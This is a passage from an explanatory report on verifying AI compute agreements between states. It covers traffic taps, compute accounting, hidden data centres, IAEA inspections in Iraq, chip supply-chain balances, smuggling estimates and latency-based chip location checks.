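Removing the variation altogether would be better. Text generation already gives bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives the same results however the requests are grouped, reportedly with little loss of speed. Provers would still have to log details such as software versions and random seeds. For training, Baker and colleagues report that in some of Choi and colleagues' experiments, random variation in the hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating.

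### Recording the traffic

A verifier can also record what the chips send each other. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data on a cluster's internal links, including the small programs that tell each chip what to do. The verifier would re-run some of these programs on trusted hardware to check that they do what the prover claims, then check whether the recorded traffic fits the declared code. If the taps covered every link, a match would be strong evidence for both 1A and 2A, but nobody has yet worked out how to make the comparison.

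Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but those links carry around a terabyte per second, and engineers would have to modify proprietary hardware to tap them. Links between servers are easier to reach, but a tap there can't capture what happens inside each server. Even at 100 gigabytes per second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it can't store all the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, taps also reveal little unless the prover shares the keys inside a secure facility.

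The device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* sits at the edge of the data centre instead, where there is far less traffic. It sends the verifier a hash of every group of data packets that enters or leaves, while the prover stores the data. It also overwrites parts of the packets in which the prover could hide messages, and evens out their timing. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the prover can check that the verifier receives only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other made.

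Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover supplies the underlying requests and outputs to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the outputs give the same hash. The odds are the same as for finding tampered chips, so about 3,000 checks will probably catch a prover that has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, the paper estimates that the prover would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of what such a data centre costs.

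These figures are calculated, because nobody has built the device. The software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a data centre of this size would send about 320,000. The design would split that load among many devices, and other researchers have built traffic-cleaning equipment that runs at 100,000 megabits per second.

A match shows that declared work explains the traffic, but the chips could also have done undeclared work, which leaves no trace at the edge if its results stay inside. The prover could train a forbidden model and keep it in the data centre until the agreement ends. Very short results could also slip out. A prover with 200,000 chips could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen times, without exceeding the normal failure rate. That is too little to copy a model but enough for a sentence or two. To rule out hidden work inside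 the data centre, the verifier has to account for the chips' time.

### Power readings and workload classification

Power meters are the simplest way to measure how busy chips are, and operators can add them to old servers. Other sensors could record temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

Power readings show fairly clearly when a chip is active, but much less clearly how many operations it performs, because its power use also depends on the type of operation, the amount of data it moves, its clock speed and the weather. The training speed of Meta's Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

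The pattern of power use over time also gives a clue to the type of work. A cloud provider, which already counts chip hours for billing, could use such data to judge whether a customer is training a model or running one. This would help a regulator find customers who misdescribe their work to an honest provider, but it would do much less against a state that controls the provider and can falsify its logs. Baker and colleagues consider classification useful but too coarse to achieve any of their subgoals, because a prohibited training run can look like an allowed one.

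### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting combines these methods. The verifier works out how much computation the chips could have done and subtracts everything it can explain:

unexplained remainder = capacity − verified use − verified idleness

The 10,000 H100s from earlier can perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the verifier confirms declared jobs totalling 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by re-running samples, and power meters show that the chips stood idle for 10 per cent of the time, the confirmed jobs and idle time account for the full capacity, so the remainder is zero.

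However, a 5 per cent error in measuring the capacity is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If an agreement capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a run that broke the cap could be smaller than the error.

The utilisation is probably the hardest figure to pin down. If the chips actually ran at 45 or 50 per cent while they were active, the same evidence leaves a large gap:

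| Utilisation while active | Capacity (10²⁵ FLOP) | Verified idleness | Verified use | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 45% | 3.5 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and that about 50 per cent is common in AI training. A cautious verifier would assume a high figure, so that an unusually efficient prover can't hide extra computation. But an honest developer who reached only 40 per cent would be unable to account for 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that it never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what utilisation is achievable in practice, and perhaps helping less efficient provers to improve.

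The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from power use. However, chips often repeat calculations during training because this is quicker than storing and fetching the results, so a prover could claim that it repeated many calculations when it was doing something else. The agreement could limit repetition, but banning it would make training considerably less efficient.

A power reading can also fit more than one kind of work. Suppose the readings from server A fit either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and those from server B fit either 200 units of training or 100 of inference. The prover runs inference on A and training on B, 400 units in all. It then declares 100 units of training on A and 100 of inference on B. It can produce real results for both and keep the other 200 units secret. To prevent this, the verifier could require that the declared work use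 each server about as efficiently as possible.

The error also grows with the number of chips and the length of the period, while a limit on the size of a run does not. If the state's 150,000 older chips ran at 40 per cent utilisation for a year, they would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A five per cent error would be roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three runs like the one in the example. Putting a sensor on each chip would reduce the error but require 150,000 sensors. Baker and colleagues conclude that off-chip methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared use.

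### Hard cases for the claim that no undeclared work ran

Data centres also use AI chips for non-AI work, such as climate models and physics simulations. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other work. Until someone finds one, he would leave some chips out of the scheme, so its guarantee would cover only chips that the prover agrees to have monitored. Baker and colleagues list several ways to reduce this gap. The prover could move the non-AI work to ordinary processors, disclose it openly if it isn't sensitive, or keep intermediate results so that the verifier can re-run samples, as with training. The verifier can also check whether the prover's claim is plausible, and investigate further if, for example, an AI company reports spending $1 billion on weather simulations.

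Duplicated work is harder to spot. If a prover runs a job once and declares it three times, each declaration passes the re-run test because the computation does produce that result. The verifier then counts three times the true amount of computation, and the prover can use the difference for hidden work. The verifier could look for near-identical jobs and require provers to reuse stored results where they reasonably can. A prover might instead declare code full of pointless calculations that it never ran, which Baker and colleagues think would be harder to counter than simple repetition.

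The verifier has no independent record of traffic or power use from before the monitors were fitted. It can ask for old checkpoints, logs and electricity bills, but the prover had sole control of most of these and could have altered them. Re-running saved training data may still show how a known model was trained, but it can't rule out that other models were trained too. On this evidence, the claim that no undeclared work ran can cover only the period since monitoring began.

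A verifier can at least make sure nothing from that period remains on the machines. Cankaya describes a memory wipe, in which the verifier fills a computer's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. A machine that returns them fast enough has no room left for anything else. The wipe takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in disks. The prover may still have a copy of an old model elsewhere.

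The difficulty with classified work is mainly political. A trusted cluster could in principle check secret military jobs without revealing them, but a state may refuse to let those jobs near a rival's equipment. The verifier must then treat the chips that ran them as unexplained. If the state reserves 500 of the 10,000 H100s for classified work, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, the same as the 5 per cent measurement error. The parties can limit this exemption by agreeing on the number of chips, but they can't rule out undeclared work on those chips.

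### Are totals enough?

Cankaya, who also led the work on fingerprinting, argues that even accurate totals are too coarse. He has in mind an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, which might require approval of each AI system before use and ban certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Neither the total FLOP nor the split between training and inference would show that someone had used an approved model for a banned purpose. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model, the hardware it ran on and when it ran. The prover would store this evidence, and the verifier would examine random samples, if necessary years later with better software.

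In his working draft, Cankaya invites criticism and asks whether this goal is too ambitious. One commenter objected that the proposal fails if a government and its companies can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about, so the parties first need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed, but said he had left the problem out because its solutions seemed more political than technical.

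How much detail the verifier needs depends on the rule. If the agreement only limits the size of training runs, a total for the computing done at a monitored site can rule out a violation there if its error is small enough, and the verifier doesn't need to know more about what ran. If the agreement bans particular uses, even a perfect total doesn't help. Providing the extra detail requires the prover to store far more sensitive material. Cankaya expects states and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent.

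He also points out that the verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. A hash may fail to match because the prover cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit, or there was an error in the checking software. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, the prover can cheat safely. The parties would need to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

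### When monitoring is as good as enforcement

Monitoring can give a verifier about as much confidence in past compliance as governed chips can, but only under demanding conditions. It has to start before the period in question and cover every chip at the site. The prover must have no unmonitored way to move data or chips in or out. The re-runs have to be reliable, and the unexplained compute, including that of any exempt chips, has to be smaller than the smallest violation that matters. Over 90 days, the 10,000 H100s in the example could comfortably meet that last condition for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP they could meet it only if the error fell to about 3 per cent and no chips were exempt.

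For rules that a chip can't measure, such as a ban on malicious use, a well-monitored site with ungoverned chips could even provide better assurance of compliance than one with governed chips. Inspectors with stored records can investigate how someone used a model and ask new questions later.

Monitoring, like a chip that only verifies, can't restrain a prover that stops cooperating. A state can expel the inspectors and unplug the taps, and if someone secretly moves the chips, the power meters and taps stay behind. Detection may also come too late. In Shavit's example, the verifier might catch a forbidden run as late as 30 days after it ends, when the prover may already have copied the model. He suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and sampling chips continuously, so the verifier has a chance to catch the run before it finishes.

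## Why rules kept on some chips say nothing about the rest

On governed chips, and on ungoverned chips under close monitoring, a verifier can become fairly sure that the prover followed the rule. It is tempting to go one step further:

1. Every chip that the inspectors checked obeyed the rule.
2. Therefore the state obeyed the rule.

This follows only if the inspectors checked all the chips that matter, meaning those that together could have broken the rule. Under the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP used earlier, 300 unchecked H100s hardly matter, because they would need about 26 years to reach it. A data centre with 50,000 H100s would take about two months.

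### Two states with the same attestations

Suppose states A and B have identical governed data centres, each with 800,000 chips. Inspectors visit both, find every mechanism intact, and collect a signed attestation from every chip. State A has no other AI chips. State B also has a hidden data centre with 50,000 H100s, where it is training a model without a licence.

The attestations from the two states are the same, apart from names and serial numbers. Each one covers only the device that signed it and the work that passed through that device, and the chips in B's hidden data centre never exchange data with the governed ones. If the verifier concludes from the attestations that A obeyed the rule, it has to conclude the same about B, and it will be wrong about B. Stronger enclosures and more inspections wouldn't help, because they would only make the verifier surer about the 800,000 governed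 chips in each state.

B's leaders also have good reason to keep their governed chips fully compliant. Aarne and Petrie point out that a developer willing to break a rule openly could move its work to chips without the mechanism. A developer breaking the rule in secret could do the same. The verifier should therefore expect a spotless record at the governed sites from both an honest state and one that cheats competently.

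### One hidden site is enough to refute compliance

"No data centre in this state did an unlicensed run" is a claim about every data centre in the state, so one unlicensed run at a hidden site would make it false. Even if a verifier finds that every site it checks followed the rules, it can't confirm the claim unless it knows that there are no other sites.

Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. A state without the capability has nothing to demonstrate. It can give a credible account of what one research team does, but it can hardly show that no other team is doing forbidden work. It can show inspectors its laws and evidence that it enforces them while secretly breaking them. Harack and colleagues mention that proof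 by exhaustion, a technique from logic, can prove a negative claim by checking every possible case. For hidden chips, that would mean searching every building in the country.

Random sampling spares inspectors this kind of effort on governed chips only because they have a register to sample from. B's hidden chips aren't on the register, so inspectors could check all 800,000 chips listed there without finding one. If they had a complete list, the hidden chips would make up about 6 per cent of it, and 300 random draws would almost certainly include one.

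Inspectors could sample places instead of chips, since maps cover the whole country. Suppose they divide a country of one million square kilometres into one-kilometre squares, one of which contains a hidden data centre. Searching 300 squares at random would give them a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it, and for a 95 per cent chance they would have to search 950,000. In practice, a verifier needs clues about where to look, and a prover can try to remove them.

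According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors deal with the asymmetry in three ways. They organise their work around declarations, which contain a limited number of concrete claims to check. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies, which gives provers a reason not to leave things out. Finally, they can rely on compute accounting, because computing power is finite. Secret chip factories would weaken compute accounting, though a country that puts most of its money and skilled people into known factories has less of both for secret ones.

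### What it means to search and find nothing

A verifier that can't prove that no hidden site exists can still ask how likely one is. Let *p* be the probability that it gives to a hidden site before searching, and *d* the chance that the search would find the site if there is one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a site exists anyway is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator is the probability that a site exists and the search misses it. The denominator adds the probability that no site exists. The formula assumes that the search never reports a site that isn't there.

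If p = 0.1 and d = 0.9, then out of 1,000 states in this position, about 100 have a hidden site. The search finds 90 of those and misses 10. The other 900 states have no hidden site, so the search finds nothing in 910 states, and 10 of these, or about 1 per cent, have one.

If half of the 1,000 states have a hidden site (p = 0.5) and the search finds half of those sites (d = 0.5), it misses 250. The search then finds nothing in 750 states, and a third of those have a hidden site.

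| Chance that the search would find a site (d) | Probability after finding nothing, if p = 0.1 | Probability after finding nothing, if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% |

The top row describes the inspection of governed chips. This inspection has d = 0 for finding hidden data centres, so it doesn't change the probability.

The two columns also show why rivals may disagree after seeing the same evidence. Nobody has a record of how often states build secret data centres, so *p* is a judgement. An ally might put it at 0.1 and an adversary at 0.5. If both accept that the search had a 90 per cent chance of success (*d* = 0.9), finding nothing lowers the ally's estimate to 1 per cent and the adversary's to 9 per cent. The adversary would need a search with *d* = 0.99 to become as confident as the ally.

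Repeating a search helps only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success. Starting from p = 0.5, ten independent searches with d = 0.5 would bring the probability of a hidden site down to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose the search uses satellite images, which reveal every hidden site above ground and none below it, and that half of all hidden sites are below ground. The first search again has d = 0.5 and brings the probability down to 33 per cent. The next nine change nothing, because any site the first search missed is underground, and the others will miss it too. To lower the probability further, the verifier has to look for signs of a site that can be detected even when it is underground.

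Concealment makes *d* hard to estimate, and usually lower than it seems. Researchers can test a search method on data centres that companies built openly, and they might find 90 per cent of them. But a state that wants to hide a data centre will study how others search, then choose a location, building and power supply that are harder to detect. If this reduces *d* from 0.9 to 0.5, a verifier that started at *p* = 0.1 and found nothing should put the chance of a hidden site at about 5 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. A state will probably build a secret site only if it expects searches to miss it, so the sites that exist are likely to be hard to find. But a search that states expect to succeed may lower *p*, because fewer of them will try to hide a site.

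### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use their nuclear material peacefully, faced this problem in Iraq. Before 1991, its inspectors went twice a year to the facilities Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that these occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the inspectors had no hard information about it.

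After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could be used for nuclear weapons, and sent the IAEA to check. The chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) shows how the declarations changed. On 18 April 1991, Iraq said it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it listed some materials and facilities. On 7 July, after inspectors had gathered strong evidence, it disclosed a substantial secret programme to enrich uranium, which can turn natural uranium into material for a bomb. The IAEA's board found on 18 July that Iraq had violated its agreement. The July declaration also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported, according to Thorne.

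His account also shows how concealment makes detection less likely, even when inspectors are in the right place. The first team reached Tuwaitha in May and found bombed buildings without equipment, burned records, and debris apparently scattered to cover traces. After the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs nearby, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. The next team followed the equipment to a military camp, where guards kept the inspectors out for three days while others removed it. Three days later the team arrived unannounced at another camp. Two inspectors climbed a water tower, saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit, and alerted colleagues, who chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

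Iraq also cheated at a declared site, Tuwaitha, where it secretly put undeclared fuel into one of the inspected reactors and separated a few grams of plutonium from that fuel. But most of the enrichment work happened where the IAEA had not been looking.

Concealment has remained a problem since then. Grossi reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had tried to sanitise locations connected with an undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s.

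### From correct declarations to complete ones

Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards at the IAEA, explained in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) why the old system, which worked like financial accounting, had missed Iraq's nuclear programme. States reported their nuclear material, and inspectors compared the reports with facility records, measured the material, and used seals and cameras to make sure nobody moved it. These checks tested whether a declaration was correct, but the system "tacitly assumed" that it was also complete. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared facilities, so they had little chance of noticing secret work that didn't use declared material.

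In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to make its inspectors better at checking that states' declarations were complete. Its board said in March 1995 that the system should verify the "correctness and completeness" of declarations. The main result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a template for an agreement that a state can sign in addition to its basic safeguards agreement. A state with such a protocol must provide information about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and about the sensitive equipment it makes and exports. Inspectors get access at short notice to every building on a nuclear site and may take environmental samples in many more places. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

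The protocol lets the IAEA reach a stronger conclusion. For a state with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, the IAEA concludes that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" (*Drawing safeguards conclusions*). For a state with both agreements, it can eventually conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA calls this the broader conclusion and first drew it in 1999.

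The IAEA's broader conclusion about a state is weaker than it seems, because it rests on a search that found nothing. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) describes it as a finding of "no indication" that the state diverted declared material, misused a facility or had undeclared material or activities. The IAEA acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible and that it aims for "credible assurances". It doesn't publish the probability that a state has a secret programme, or the probability that IAEA inspectors would have found one.

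The IAEA is also slow to draw this broader conclusion. For 2024, it did so for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements, while for 61 it could draw a conclusion only about declared material. In a 2026 statement, the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, still counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 under evaluation. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about 13 states that have an old type of agreement for countries with little nuclear material. That agreement gives it no right to carry out verification, so d = 0 in the formula and it learns nothing about them.

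### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

The IAEA can look for undeclared nuclear work because it needs special equipment and leaves what Goldschmidt called "observable tell-tale traces in the environment". A sample taken in or around a building can reveal what people did there. Data centres use electricity and give off heat, but training a model doesn't leave a residue that distinguishes it from other computing. If a state removes the chips before inspectors arrive, samples from the building won't show what the chips computed.

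Evidence of a violation is also much easier to move for AI than for uranium enrichment. Iraq needed a convoy of heavy vehicles to move its enrichment equipment, and it failed to blow up some of the magnets because they were too thick. A model's weights fit on a disk that someone can carry out in a bag. The owner can then delete every other copy and return the chips to ordinary work. Even if inspectors find the site, they may establish only that the state failed to declare it, not whether anyone broke the training rule there.

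Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly stable idea of how much material is too much. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", based on what a state would need for one explosive device. Experts from its member states have helped it define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so it can estimate how long each route to a weapon would take and focus on the quickest. For AI, the corresponding amount of compute keeps falling, because better algorithms reduce how much a given capability requires.

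Advanced AI chips are easier to count than uranium. Iraq imported some of its unreported uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, but it extracted the rest from its own ore as a by-product of making fertiliser. A state can't do anything similar with advanced AI chips, because they come from a handful of factories. A verifier therefore has a better chance of learning how many exist, even when it can't find them all.

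### Can released models reveal secret training?

Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to draw conclusions about hidden sites without finding them. If developers can prove which training runs took place in their governed data centres, outsiders can check whether every publicly available model matches one of those runs. If every model does, none of them came from a secret run. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, so a company is unlikely to pay for one it can never release. A large secret run is therefore unlikely to have taken place.

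The outsiders need a way to tell which model they are dealing with, since users normally reach a model over the internet and never see its weights. The strongest method would be to run released models on governed chips too, so that the chips can attest to each model's identity. A weaker method would be to compare a model's answers and performance with those of a copy running on governed chips.

The argument holds for published models if the matching is reliable. The missing list isn't a problem for these models, because releasing a model publicly puts it on the list. A state or company that trained a model in secret couldn't sell it openly without revealing the training run.

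The inference from published models to all models is much weaker, because it depends on how often the owner of a secret model would publish it. If owners would eventually release 90 per cent of secretly trained models, and the matching would catch 95 per cent of those, *d* is about 0.86. A verifier that started at *p* = 0.1 would then end up below 2 per cent. If owners would release only 20 per cent, *d* falls to 0.19 and the verifier ends up at about 8 per cent.

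Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some developers may want a forbidden model purely for internal use. They expect this to become less likely if training costs keep rising, but more capable models are also worth more to their owners. A company could use an unreleased model to write its software or do its research, and earn back the training costs through other products. It could also use the secret model to generate training data for a second model, then train that one openly on governed chips. The second model would match a verified run, and outsiders would find nothing wrong unless someone examined where the data came from.

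A developer can also release a model only to a few selected customers or to one government ministry, and outsiders who check only publicly available models would never see it. They also can't match a model that its owner plans to publish next year, so the method is least informative about the most recent runs.

The commercial argument hardly applies to states. A government that trains a model for its military or intelligence services doesn't need to sell it, and has good reason to keep it secret even if no agreement forbids it. Aarne and Petrie also warn that if verification covers only selected data centres, governments may fear that others are training models elsewhere, and an AI race between them could continue in secret. They think it would be quite difficult to prove conclusively that a government has no secret data centres, partly because it may be able to make companies falsify their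 records. Matching released models could therefore reassure a regulator about companies that depend on selling access to their models, but it would do little to reassure a state worried about a rival's military.

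## Counting chips to limit how many can be unaccounted for

If a verifier knows how many chips a state received and can account for most of them, the remainder is the most the state could be hiding, wherever they are. The figure of 50,000 missing H100-equivalents in the state with a million chips comes from this subtraction, and nobody has found a data centre that holds them. The limit is only as accurate as the records that track chips from manufacture to disposal.

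### From the factory to the scrapyard

Chips are easiest to track when they are made, because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, using lithography machines that only ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the two. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration would let a verifier track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation. The agreement would require any factory the verifier could not track to stop production.

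| Step | Record | Who holds it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers processed and share of chips that pass testing | Chip factory | Outsiders don't know the pass rate exactly |
| Memory and packaging | Memory delivered, finished packages | Memory makers, packaging companies | Companies keep stock or spoil parts |
| Sale | Invoices and revenue | Chip designer, server assembler | The buyer isn't the final user |
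| Shipping | Customs declarations | Customs authorities at both ends | Smugglers relabel the goods |
| Installation | Serial numbers, locations | Data-centre operator | The operator falsifies the list |
| Resale | Contract | Broker and new owner | Nobody reports the sale |
| Scrapping | Receipt for destruction | Owner and recycler | The chip still works and somebody sells it |

Inspectors can check different companies' records against each other. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes one such check, which converts chip sales into the memory, packaging and wafers those chips required and compares the result with estimates of supply. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory. A plant that secretly packaged 50,000 extra chips would need 300,000 extra stacks, so it would have to get a memory maker to falsify its records too. Wafer counts are a weaker check. If inspectors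 know only that between 65 and 75 per cent of chips pass testing, the same wafers could have produced about 15 per cent more working chips at the top of that range than at the bottom.

After the sale, the records are scattered among many more companies. A registry would bring them together by listing each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every transfer. The verifier would also need a census, a physical count on a fixed date, to check the registry. If a missing chip turns up at a market or repair shop, the verifier can use its serial number to trace it to its last registered owner.

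### The chip balance

The calculation is simple:

chips unaccounted for = chips delivered − chips verifiably scrapped − chips declared

For the state in the example, in H100-equivalents:

1,020,000 − 20,000 − 950,000 = 50,000

If the figure for deliveries could be wrong by 2 per cent, or about 20,000, the remainder is between roughly 30,000 and 70,000. The error is proportionally much larger in the remainder than in deliveries, because the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. A cautious verifier would take 70,000 as the limit. The unaccounted-for chips may be in one hidden data centre or in many, or some may be in a warehouse.

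The state can also make the remainder look smaller by declaring chips it doesn't have. If it hides 50,000 chips and declares 50,000 that don't exist, the balance comes out at zero. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that the declared chips are there, which they can do by checking a random sample of serial numbers.

Smuggling into the state causes a different error. The smuggled chips were counted as deliveries to another country, so they show up as a shortfall in that country's balance and don't appear in the balance of the state that now has them. The verifier therefore needs a balance for every country that receives chips, and has to consider that chips missing from one country may be running in another.

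### Lost chips and deniability

Honest owners lose track of chips too. Equipment burns out, a company goes bankrupt, or a technician throws away a broken server without documenting it. If 1 per cent of chips disappeared from the records this way every year, a state with a million chips would lose about 10,000 a year, and could explain a gap of 50,000 as five years of ordinary losses.

Random variation in losses would hide few diverted chips. If every chip had exactly a 1 per cent risk of being lost each year, independently of the others, the yearly total would nearly always fall between 9,700 and 10,300, and 1,000 extra missing chips would stand out. But nobody knows the rate that precisely, and it probably differs between operators. If honest operators lose anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, a careful state that loses only 5,000 chips a year could divert another 10,000 each year, or 50,000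 over five years, while its reported losses stayed within the normal range.

This is why the formula subtracts only chips that were *verifiably* scrapped. If owners must hand in dead chips before removing them from the register, a claimed loss no longer reduces the remainder. The parties might still allow for fires and thefts. An allowance of 0.1 per cent a year would come to 5,000 chips over five years, and the verifier should assume that a state wanting to cheat will use all of it.

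### How much of the world's stock anyone can trace

The real world is far from such a system. In the best public count, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners but placed only 15 per cent of the total in identified facilities. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, 1.12 million were in a general category for China and 3.36 million in a category that mixed smaller companies with unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They take that number, which is 20 times the gap in the example, as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

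Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. That implies a total of around 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million figure probably measures capacity rather than the number of physical chips. A 5 per cent error in the total could explain the whole gap in the example.

The count is based on company accounts rather than inspections. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it relies mainly on the revenue that chip companies record when they deliver to their immediate customers, who may be server assemblers. The chips may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months after that delivery. The count also leaves out unsold stock.

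A chip count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google, equal to a tenth of the total in the older count.

Epoch AI began publishing national shares of AI compute in October 2026. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. These figures help with a national balance, but they can't show which building a chip is in.

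None of this shows what the chips are used for. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their compute, which the ownership data list under the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes the separate project Epoch needed to estimate how much compute the leading developers use. The project covers five developers and gives one figure for each, combining research, training and inference.

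### What smuggling shows about tracking

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling around these restrictions is a good test of how well anyone can track chips that people are trying to hide. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears.

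Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute, and a count based on official sales would have missed them.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the known cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Then it looked at the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal, and multiplied the number of sellers by how much each might sell. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, though both depend on guesses. Epoch's guess for the share of smuggling that is detected ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, which would put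 the true total between 1.25 and 10 times the known amount.

According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia called the diversion found by authorities and the press "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. But Epoch's known cases alone would equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself. Most of these cases are allegations that no court has confirmed, so Nvidia could still be right about the chips proven to have arrived.

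Two cases account for most of the 300,000. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The sales records named a real buyer, but it had no room to store or use so many servers. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly say $510 million worth reached China.

The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and works almost exactly like a chip balance. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100). When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 chips amounts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most of the missing chips seem to be newer and faster than the H100. The gap doesn't show whether the missing chips were smuggled, and Epoch's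 model allows that none were. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.

Customs records can reveal a gap without any inspection, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, also found diverted chips in government records, but it searched only six months of records and says its count almost certainly understates the problem.

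### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would let the verifier check on chips after the sale without visiting them. In the version that Transformer describes, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with its private key. The server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after *t* seconds can be at most

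distance = speed of light × t / 2

from the server. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it must be less than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Several servers in different places would narrow the area further.

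Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. It fails if someone copies the key out of the chip and uses it to answer from another machine near the server. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet doesn't answer, so the verifier learns that it has lost track of the chip but not where the chip went. Real networks also add delays, so the method is better at establishing which country a chip is in than which building.

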